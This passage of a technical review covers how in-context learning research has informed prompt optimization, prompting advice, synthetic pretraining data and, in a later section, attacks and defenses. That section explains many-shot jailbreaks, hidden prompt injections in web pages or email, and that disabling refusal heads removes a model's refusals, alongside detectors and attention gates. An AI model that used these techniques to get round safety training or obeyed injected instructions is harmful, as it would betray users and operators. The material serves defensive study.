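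Davidson and colleagues conclude that their results support giving a model both instructions and examples. This was already common practice, so the finding helps explain the practice but gives no reason to change it.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical paper that doesn't use interpretability, gives more specific advice. It treats a prompt as evidence about which task the user wants. An unfamiliar instruction, such as "revert" in its Indian English sense of "reply", counts against the right task only once, while every good example counts in its favor. Suppose the word makes the wrong task 100 times as likely as the right one, and each example favors the right one by 3 to 1. After four examples, the right task is still slightly less likely, at 81 to 100, but a fifth makes it more likely, at 243 to 100.

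If the unfamiliar wording changes from one example to the next, each new wording can again lower the probability the model gives to the right task, and the evidence from the examples may never outweigh this. So a writer who must use unusual terms should use the same ones throughout. The proof assumes that the model responds to unfamiliar wording in a fairly regular way, which real models may not do.

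### Improving prompts from outputs alone

The method in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* might seem to belong with interpretability because it adjusts the vectors that represent a prompt. It works by checking how probable the model finds each answer in the demonstrations, given the text before it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score for the whole prompt is

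0.6 × average confidence + 0.3 × tenth-percentile token probability + 0.1 × average gain from one example to the next

The second term guards against a few very improbable tokens that a good average would hide. The third term counts a fall in confidence as zero. The method makes small random changes to the demonstrations' input vectors, estimates which direction raises the score, and moves the vectors in that direction without changing the words of the prompt.

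Saglam and Kalogerias use only the model's input and output, with no measurements from the layers between. They mention research on label words and task representations but place it outside their scope. Their method raised average accuracy on 12 tasks that use meaningless strings from 67 to 71 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 65 to 72 in Qwen3-4B and from 45 to 48 in Gemma 2 2B. No task got worse, but exact copying did not improve. The slowest searches took about a minute per query. The method also needs access to the input vectors, which commercial services don't usually give.

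*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the text of the prompt instead. The optimizer runs a task with the current prompt, then has a language model read the transcript, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler error message, and propose a revised prompt. If the revision does better on a small batch of problems, it joins a pool of candidates. When choosing which candidate to revise next, the optimizer favors those that score highest on at least one problem.

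One task is answering questions that need two searches. The instruction for the second search began as one line naming the inputs and the output. The final version explained how to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

| Method | What it uses | Models tested | Average gain |
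|---|---|---|---|
| Label re-weighting | Attention, plus extra labeled examples | GPT2-XL | 16.7 points |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Input vectors and output probabilities | Three open models, 2B to 8B | 3 to 7 points |
| MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer | Outputs and scores | Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.6% |
| GEPA | Outputs, scores and written feedback | Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini | 13% |

The rows cover different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. The largest gain is the least relevant to current practice, because it comes from a model released in 2019 that scored below chance on one of the four tasks. GEPA also works with commercial models and produces ordinary text that people can read, edit and reuse. In tests with Qwen3 8B, it outperformed a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6 percent on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

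### What the prompting guides advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends examples that are relevant, diverse and set apart from the instructions by tags. Diverse examples make the model less likely to pick up an unintended pattern, such as the copying rule in "put → put". OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* also recommends showing diverse inputs.

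Advice on how many examples to include has become more cautious. In 2024 Anthropic suggested three to five and wrote, "More examples = better performance". Its current guide recommends a few well-crafted ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to remove repeated examples and keep those that meet a product requirement or correct a measured gap. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and reduced token use by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of cutting examples from that of cutting instructions and tool descriptions.

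Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites interpretability in its advice on examples, even though researchers at Anthropic discovered induction heads. Both companies tell developers to rely on testing. OpenAI, for instance, suggests removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same evaluation. Interpretability may have influenced the people who wrote the guides, but they could have worked out all of this advice from such tests.

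### Examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and examples can interfere with that. OpenAI advised users of its o-series reasoning models to start without examples and add them if needed, The Decoder reported.

Some later results support that caution. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on problems that alter the rules of everyday situations. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open reasoning model, answered every question correctly without examples, but its accuracy fell to between 88 and 98 percent, depending on the rules, when examples were added to the prompt. Nearly all the other models lost accuracy too, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, a non-reasoning model, which fell from 89 to 67 percent on one set of rules.

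The content of the examples seems to matter more. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts containing three examples with prompts containing none. The examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised them for most models in question answering and summarization. The mathematics and science examples gave only final answers, which may have led the models to skip their reasoning. That would fit the finding that function vectors carry a prompt's format as well as its task, but the benchmark measured only the models' outputs, not their internal workings.

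Yandex found something similar when it tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Examples could limit how long a model reasoned on harder problems, so Yandex left them out of those prompts.

Examples with explanations can also show a model which evidence to use. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models that reasoned step by step without examples scored 0.563 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding worked examples raised the average to 0.648, which is still poor. With the examples, Qwen3-8B gave more weight to specific warning signs of dementia, such as stroke and delirium, and less to general heart risks.

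Recent models can still learn a lot from examples without reasoning first. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested them on a puzzle in which fruit names stand for points in a network and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent accuracy when given 32 examples. The result doesn't show whether the examples would still help with reasoning on.

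Anthropic says in its guide that worked examples help when its models reason, and recommends that each one show a problem, the method and the expected answer. The guide gives no figures to support this, but the advice is consistent with Yandex's results on MATH-500 and with the explanation proposed in *DeepSEA*.

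## Training data designed to produce induction heads

Language models learn to use examples in a prompt during pretraining, mostly from text that nobody wrote for that purpose. If induction heads drive in-context learning, then data that makes them form sooner should produce a better model, or an equally good one with less compute. Researchers have worked out much of what makes these heads form in small models. Attempts to use that knowledge in pretraining have had mixed results, and the most direct test showed no benefit.

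### Data that rewards looking back

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels in its weights or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels, which it could get right only by looking back in the sequence.

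The model learned from context much better as the share of bursty training sequences increased, meaning sequences in which items appear in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labeled had already appeared three times. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also helped, as did giving each character several possible labels or showing it in different handwriting. All these changes made memorizing harder or less useful. Gibson and colleagues' transformers likewise used induction only when there was too much to memorize.

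Most models learned either to memorize characters or to infer them from context, each at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by making a character's frequency proportional to 1/rankᵅ, so that a few characters were common and most were rare. With α = 1, the model memorized the common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve, and words are bursty too, so ordinary text already has much of what a designer might want to add. In some runs, the ability to learn from context also faded as training continued.

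### Three parts that depend on each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms. They gave two-layer transformers a simpler version of the character task, with two labeled characters and a query, and assigned new labels in every sequence so that memorizing them would not help. For a long time the models guessed between the two labels. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

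To explain the delay, the researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed some activations at the values a working circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest. This separated the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, the matching of the query to the right key, and the copying of the label to the output. When copying was the only part left to learn, it improved smoothly from the start. Matching did nearly the same when it was the only part left.

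A simplified version of their toy model explains why the parts hold each other up. Suppose the output is the product abc and the target is 1. Gradient descent then changes a at a rate of

(1 − abc) × bc

The rate is about 0.01 if all three start at 0.1, but 0.9 if b and c are already 1. Each part is of little use until the others work, so all three improve slowly at first and then quickly together.

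More characters delayed learning to match, and more labels delayed learning to copy. Chan's finding that more characters help is consistent with this, because the variety in that study discouraged memorizing, which was not an option in this experiment. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models, though they did not test this.

They also found that models trained with only one head in the second layer, instead of eight, reached the same near-perfect accuracy, but slightly later.

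### A numerical example of the delay

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer grows in proportion to the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context. The transformer's task is to read the pairs and then, when one of the items appears again, give its label.

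Before training, both layers spread attention evenly over the context. The second layer therefore receives the right label mixed with all the others, at a strength of about 1/N. Through the first layer, each item also reaches the label that follows it at a strength of about 1/N. Learning to match depends on both signals, so it proceeds at a rate of about 1/N².

For illustration, suppose the head takes 1,000 training steps to form with eight pairs, and each step uses one sequence of 2N + 1 tokens:

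| Pairs in context | Steps until the head forms | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 132,000 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 1,040,000 |
| 64 | 64,000 | 8,256,000 |

With eight times as many pairs, the head takes 64 times as many steps and nearly 500 times as many tokens.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs don't overlap, and that the right pair always comes last. Real text is also easier than a list of equally likely pairs, because a name that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this burstiness speeds up the formation of induction heads by shortening the effective context. If so, developers might start training with short or repetitive texts, an idea the researchers leave to future work. Building the look-back at the previous token into a layer reduces the same delay, because the model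 no longer has to learn that part.

### Adding copying data to pretraining

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the idea directly by inserting snippets into the Pile, each consisting of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. All versions of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets left less compute for ordinary text.

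The function tasks in the table are 19 simple exercises, such as capitalizing a word, from Todd and colleagues' collection, each with ten demonstrations. The benchmark score is the average across 14 standard tests, each with three demonstrations.

| | Text only | Forward copying | Reverse copying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function tasks, 0.13B (%) | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Function tasks, 0.5B (%) | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
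| Function tasks, 1B (%) | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Benchmarks, 1B (%) | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Perplexity, 1B | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Copying data made almost no difference on the benchmarks, where small models score close to chance on many tests. On the function tasks, the largest model did clearly better without copying data, and the gap was wide even when the answer was in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, the text-only model was right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the one trained on forward copying.

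Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2 percent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This reduced the text-only 1B model's score on the function tasks by 19.5 percent and the forward-copying model's by 14.5 percent. Disabling random heads reduced the scores by 4.0 and 2.6 percent, respectively. Sabry and Belz conclude that copying data can make induction heads more visible without making them "load-bearing", that is, without making the model rely on them.

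The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. They write that copying data reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. In the 1B models, 12 of the selected heads had a positive induction score after training on text alone, and only 6 did after forward copying. Accuracy therefore fell most where the data had failed to strengthen the heads. At 0.5B, mixed copying produced slightly more induction heads and a slightly higher score, but the difference is small enough to be noise. They also measured only finished models, and by "earlier" heads they mean heads in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether any heads formed sooner in training.

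Models trained with copying data had worse perplexity at every size, and much of the difference may be because they trained on less text. The snippets were short, but the comparison deliberately excluded the compute that could be saved by packing them tightly beside other text. The study is better evidence that random copying is a poor substitute for text than that stronger induction heads are useless.

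### Brackets before text

A more promising method trains the model on all the artificial data first. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models briefly on a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules, before training them on web text. Their best language, k-Shuffle Dyck, uses many kinds of brackets. Every opening bracket must eventually be closed, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". The researchers chose their languages using theories of grammar and of what transformers can compute, not research on induction heads.

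The first experiments used models with 160 million parameters, trained on 665 million tokens of text. They compared the bracket stage with no first stage, with random strings, and with the same number of steps on additional text. Brackets gave the lowest loss. About 30 million tokens of them were enough, and using more made the results worse.

One of the other languages was pure copying, with strings such as "123123". It matches the induction task most closely. Training on it raised accuracy on a grammar test but didn't reduce the loss on text, however long the training lasted. If practice at copying were the main benefit, this language should have been among the best.

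Hu and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss when its training included a bracket stage (1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, rather than 1.63 billion of text alone). But 1.63 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, induction heads began to form only after about 2.5 billion tokens, so the model trained only on text may not have had time to catch up.

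The researchers also checked whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, then disabled the other half. The model did much better than when they disabled a random half, so the bracket heads were still important. They didn't determine whether any of these heads were induction heads, and didn't test few-shot learning.

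### Larger tests in 2026

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the bracket stage on models with up to 7 billion parameters. After 21 billion tokens, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Spending the same number of initial steps on ordinary text changed the scores by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. In a longer run at 3 billion parameters, the bracket model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket stage took about a billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

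Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation resembles the induction account. The bracket stage improved the models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations of model size and training data, but it had no consistent effect on grammar. The artificial tasks that helped all require finding a particular earlier position, while a task that only required removing duplicates lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. However, retrieval and benchmark scores didn't always improve together. In one run of 100 billion tokens, the bracket model finished 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks but slightly behind on retrieval. They also didn't measure induction heads, and seven of their ten benchmarks used no demonstrations.

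*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also reports gains from abstract data, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. For language, the best results on larger datasets came from keeping only the feed-forward weights from the first stage. This discards any attention heads the model had formed, so induction heads can't explain all of the gains.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, however, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same total compute and found that artificial data never reduced the loss on text more than additional text did. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again worked better than adding artificial data. For a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, neither brackets nor patterns from cellular automata (grids whose cells change by a fixed rule) improved the loss or the average benchmark score.

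They also found a likely reason for some earlier successes. In a 400-million-parameter model, they reproduced the reported 5.4 percent reduction in perplexity from the automata patterns. They then gave the token vectors smaller random starting values, which alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent and eliminated the advantage of the artificial data. With the best starting values, adding a stage of artificial data still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion.

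Stern and colleagues focused on loss, while Yamaguchi's team focused on benchmarks and used larger models. Yamaguchi's team tried only one choice of starting values, and most of their results come from single runs. Their baseline trained on extra text may be too easy to beat, because they reset the optimizer between the two stages, which Stern's team found harmful when both stages use text. A gain at 3 or 7 billion parameters remains possible, but it needs a test against a better-tuned ordinary model.

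### When an earlier head would matter

Induction heads form so early in ordinary training that data designed to produce them sooner would save little time. If such data made them appear after 1 billion tokens instead of 5 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have them for an additional 0.04 percent of its training, and it would have them by the end either way.

An early start on induction would produce a lasting improvement only if it helped the model learn something else. That could be function-vector heads, since Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to them, but Şahin and colleagues' model formed such heads even with most induction suppressed. An early advantage can also disappear. Stern's models began to lose their skill on the artificial data as soon as training switched to text. Mixing that data into every batch prevented this, but didn't clearly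 improve the models' predictions of text.

To show that forming induction heads earlier helps, researchers would have to record when the heads form and continue training long after the ordinary model has formed its own. The model with earlier heads would then have to gain more from demonstrations, measured as its score with them minus its score without them. This advantage would have to hold across several random seeds, with equal compute and well-tuned starting weights. The researchers would also have to repeat the run on the same data while preventing early induction, for example by clamping the heads. If the advantage then disappeared, it could be attributed to the heads. None of these studies reports such a result.

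## Many-shot attacks and defenses against them

A long prompt can teach a model bad behavior in the same way that it teaches a task. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that models comply with harmful requests more often when the prompt contains more examples of an assistant doing so. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Defenders have since tried retraining models, adding text to prompts, and monitoring or adjusting attention heads.

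### The power law

The Anthropic team measured how improbable a model found a given harmful answer. Call this L, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so a lower L means a more effective attack. With n examples in the prompt, L roughly followed a power law:

L = C / n^α, or log L = log C − α log n

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. Its intercept, log C, reflects how strongly the model resists when given very few examples, and its slope, −α, reflects how quickly more examples reduce that resistance.

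The numbers in the next table are invented. An attack counts as practical there once L falls to 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14 percent.

| Invented model | C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defense | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Higher intercept | 32 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Flatter slope | 8 | 0.1 | about 1 million |
| No slope | 8 | 0 | no number is enough |

Raising the intercept makes the attack 16 times as long but doesn't prevent it. When Anthropic fine-tuned models to refuse many-shot prompts, the intercept rose and the slope hardly changed, so the training "merely delayed the jailbreak". A delay can be enough to protect a model with a short context, but some current models accept a million tokens.

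Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, and Anthropic concluded that many-shot jailbreaking is probably a special case of in-context learning. If so, a defense that removes the curve's slope could also stop the model from learning useful tasks. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, though, because very different systems produce it. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits power laws to the errors of video models. In one case, the error fell by 5.9 percent each time the number of examples doubled.

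Anthropic's researchers also showed mathematically that simplified induction heads can produce power laws. They did not test whether induction heads cause the effect in real models.

### Fine-tuning that flattens the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples: many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company hosting the model strips a user's text of the markers that separate speakers, so an attacker has to imitate them.

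The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which contained 48 examples (28 in the third set).

| Appropriate answers (%) | No defense | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
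| Insults to the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning also eliminated the downward slope in three of the four sets. In set 1 the slope remained, but was about half as steep as with sanitization alone. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that attacks on set 1 would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That fits within Llama 3.1 8B's limit of 128,000 tokens, but they took the limit to be 8,192 and so considered such an attack too long to be a threat. On that set, their training may also have only delayed the attack.

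Fine-tuning had mild side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did just as well on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples. In long ordinary conversations, however, Claude rated the original model's answers better 53 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model's answers contained less explanation and fewer lists.

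Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success partly to including imitated markers in the training data. The length of the training attacks may also matter, because a model trained only on short attacks may not generalize to long ones. Their training attacks had between 8 and 65 examples, while Anthropic's had at most ten.

They also tried a method closer to interpretability, adding vectors to the model's activations in the hope that it would treat the fake dialogue as the user's text and not its own. Every version either had too little effect or also disrupted normal processing. Training the model to use the vectors didn't reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

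### A refusal at the end of the prompt

Changing the prompt worked better for Anthropic against many-shot attacks than fine-tuning had. In one case, adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent, while adding examples of refusals before the text reduced it only to 54 percent.

An example of a refusal is far more effective after the user's text than earlier in the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of every prompt. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, this reduced the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5 to 4.2 percent. The rate was 58.0 percent when the refusal was at the start and 42.5 percent when it was in the middle. With the refusal at the end, the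 rate stayed at or below about 4 percent even with 256 harmful examples.

SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per query. In one test, Llama refused 9.2 percent of the harmless requests with SafeEnd, up from 9.0 percent without it. SafeEnd also works with commercial models and reduced GPT-4o's rate from 10.2 to 4.5 percent. But the main tests used four existing types of attack and did not include an attacker who knew about the added refusal and tried to counter it.

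Chen and colleagues derived the method from the theory that in-context learning resembles gradient descent. They found that as harmful examples accumulated, the model's activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily toward those for harmless requests. On their account, each example acts like a small step of harmful training, and the refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction.

This explanation doesn't fit the method well. Attention in these models reads only earlier positions, so text placed after a request can affect only later activations, not those at the request itself. Their approximation also adds up the effects of the examples regardless of order, so it doesn't predict that position should matter so much. A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to the most recent text.

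### Detecting injected instructions from attention

Interpretability contributes more directly to defenses against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model will process for a user. The attacker doesn't need a long prompt, but the problem is similar because the model treats text in its context as a guide to what it should do.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that in certain heads, an injection draws attention away from the user's instruction. To find these heads, they used 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with a simple injected instruction. For each head they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the original instruction. They kept a head if

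(μ₁ − 4σ₁) − (μ₂ + 4σ₂) > 0

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the harmless sentences, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the attacks. For example, a head with a mean of 0.60 on harmless text and 0.20 under attack, and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, would pass because 0.48 is greater than 0.40. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3 percent of heads passed, or about three of 1,024.

The detector averages the attention to the instruction over these heads and flags the input if the average is too low. Hung and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. It scored between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models and two datasets, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On one dataset, using all of Llama's heads instead of the selected ones reduced the score from 0.986 to 0.821.

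An operator can't tell from AUROC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold and on how common attacks are. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95 percent of injections but flags 5 percent of harmless documents. In 100,000 documents, it would raise 95 correct alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones. A company that screens everything its agents read would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

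### Results in agent tasks

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the detector on agents, which read long outputs from tools such as banking software. They compared it with their variant, AttnDA, which uses every head and learns a weight for each. The figures are average AUROC scores for the five models that Hung and colleagues had used.

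| Test | Attention Tracker, original data | AttnDA, original data | AttnDA, data from the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (email) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tasks with several steps) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original detector, Attention Tracker, was barely better than guessing. In the smallest model, attention to the user's instruction increased under attack in 42 percent of heads, and Attention Tracker ignores such heads by design. AttnDA can use them, but it needs training data from the setting where it will run. Trained on any of the other tests, it scored no more than 0.65 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, so these figures are rough.

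The detector doesn't require running the model again, but it increases memory use because it needs part of the table of attention weights, which fast attention software avoids storing in full. In Kawasaki and Lee's setup, peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Storing only the last token's weights would reduce this.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) explains part of the uneven record with a comparison on newer models, using 2,000 attacks on each. It separates the injections that the model obeyed from those it ignored. It also tests PIShield, a classifier trained on the model's activations to recognize prompts that contain an injection.

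| AUROC | Obeyed injections | Ignored injections |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker was better at finding the attacks that worked, which matter most to an operator. This makes sense, because a model that follows an injected instruction must attend to it while generating its answer. PIShield was better at finding obvious attacks, which the model often identified and did not follow anyway. *BASIS* (2026) combines both kinds of signal, using one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it will take effect. According to Gupta and Tembey, its presence probe detected injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which ones would succeed, while a probe trained for that purpose scored 0.953.

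Fewer researchers have tested detectors against attacks designed to evade them. Gupta and Tembey used the model's responses to strengthen some attacks, but never used the detectors' scores. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes an attention-based detector and reports that an attack optimized against it increased missed detections only slightly.

### Gates on attention

A gate can limit an injection's influence while still letting the model read the text, whereas a detector can only flag it. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) label each token as trusted, untrusted or formatting. Each attention head then multiplies its attention to each kind of token by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate. DySCO uses the same technique to boost tokens rather than weaken them. A gate of 0.1 on a web page, for example, would reduce the page's share of a head's attention from 50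 percent to about 9 percent.

Llama 3.3 70B needs only 46,080 of these numbers, and its original weights stay fixed. Training rewards the model for following the user's instruction instead of the injected one. Shilov and colleagues compared this defense with SecAlign, a strong defense that fine-tunes the model on similar data. To test both, they trained another language model to write attacks, using only the target model's responses as feedback.

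| | Strongest such attack, success (%) | MMLU-Pro, no examples (%) | MMLU-Pro, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| With SecAlign | 85 | 71.6 | 59.4 |
| With gates | 10 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| With SecAlign | 82 | 68.6 | 16.1 |
| With gates | 1 | 67.9 | 54.8 |

SecAlign badly damaged Llama's performance on prompts that contain examples, while the gates hardly affected it. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on single questions taught the model habits that fail in other formats. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided such damage by using more varied training data.

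The low attack success rates may somewhat overstate how well the gates work. An attacking model learns from its successful attempts, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS model had few to learn from, since only 3.2 percent of its training attempts succeeded. The attacks that did best against the gates came from a model trained against SecAlign.

Gates also need a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose text is trusted, so the gates should have little effect on the harmful examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) addresses jailbreaks. It strengthens or weakens the outputs of about 20 percent of a model's heads, by amounts that depend on the input.

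These defenses draw on the finding that attention heads specialize, which research on induction heads helped establish. Shilov and colleagues cite copying heads and Attention Tracker as reasons to expect that each head could have its own gate. Training sets the gates, so no one has to know what each head does. None of the defenses described here uses function vectors.

### Who has gained more

Defenders have gained more than attackers from the accounts of attention heads. Researchers found the many-shot effect by testing behavior, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about a model's internals. The defenses Attention Tracker and the gates depend on reading or changing attention. But the best results against many-shot attacks came from fine-tuning and from adding text to the prompt, neither of which requires an account of heads. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current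 mechanistic methods can handle the failures that matter most for safety.

Some findings could help both attackers and defenders. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied several kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot ones. They found that successful attacks suppress some of the heads that contribute to refusal, while other heads continue to signal that the request is harmful. Their detector uses the remaining signal and needs no training. But disabling a few of the vulnerable heads was enough to make a model answer requests it normally refuses. Only someone who controls the model can disable heads, and that person could also use fine-tuning, which can remove the safety training from any open-weight model.

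A company that hosts a closed model can monitor activations that attackers never see. Its customers have to rely on the company or on methods like SafeEnd. In tests of the gates, attackers who saw only the model's responses succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. When Shilov and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the gated GPT-OSS model, an automated search succeeded in more than half of the test cases, though it needed roughly three times as much computation as against the undefended model. The search used the model's weights directly and didn't require knowing what any head does.

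Open weights weaken the defender's advantage in two ways. People who run their own copy of a model can remove a detector or a gate. Attackers who target someone else's service can't do that, but if the service uses a public model with a published defense, they can practice on an identical copy until an attack works.

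## What the cases share, where they differ, and why uptake has been limited

The most widely used results, hybrid models and short convolutions, are only loosely connected to research on how in-context learning works. Methods that are much more closely connected to it, such as task vectors, are little used outside research. The table compares the eight cases by whether the designers credit the findings, whether the findings added to what behavior alone showed, what each method gained over a matched baseline, and whether people rely on the result.

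| Case | Do designers credit the findings? | Did the findings add to what behavior showed? | Gain in ability | Gain in cost | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Yes | Yes for H3's shift, little for Hyena | On text, large over older state space models, none over transformers without added attention | Faster on very long texts | In DNA models, through later versions |
| Hybrid models | A few do, mostly through recall tests | Little | Small, in some tests | Large savings in memory | Widely |
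| Built-in look-back | Some do | Partly, since others found it independently | Modest, in models up to 8 billion parameters | Fewer training tokens for the same score | Widely, as short convolutions |
| Retrieval heads | Yes | Yes, though training often picks the heads | A few points, from search and steering | Up to 2.55 times less memory | Mainly in research software |
| Task and function vectors | Yes | Yes | Rarely any over demonstrations | Large over uncached prompts, small over cached ones | No known product |
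| Examples in prompts | Rarely | Little | Large only in an old, weak model | Some, most of which caching now provides | No sign of it in prompting guides |
| Training data | Yes for copying data, no for brackets | Yes for copying data | None from copying, disputed for brackets | Disputed | No known use |
| Defenses against attacks | Yes for those that use attention | Yes for those that use attention | Much better resistance to injected instructions | None | No known use |

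In most of the cases, gains in efficiency are clearer than gains in ability. A developer who knows where a mechanism sits can tell which parts of the model don't need full attention or a full cache, and can save memory by removing them there. Ability can improve only if the model was missing something.

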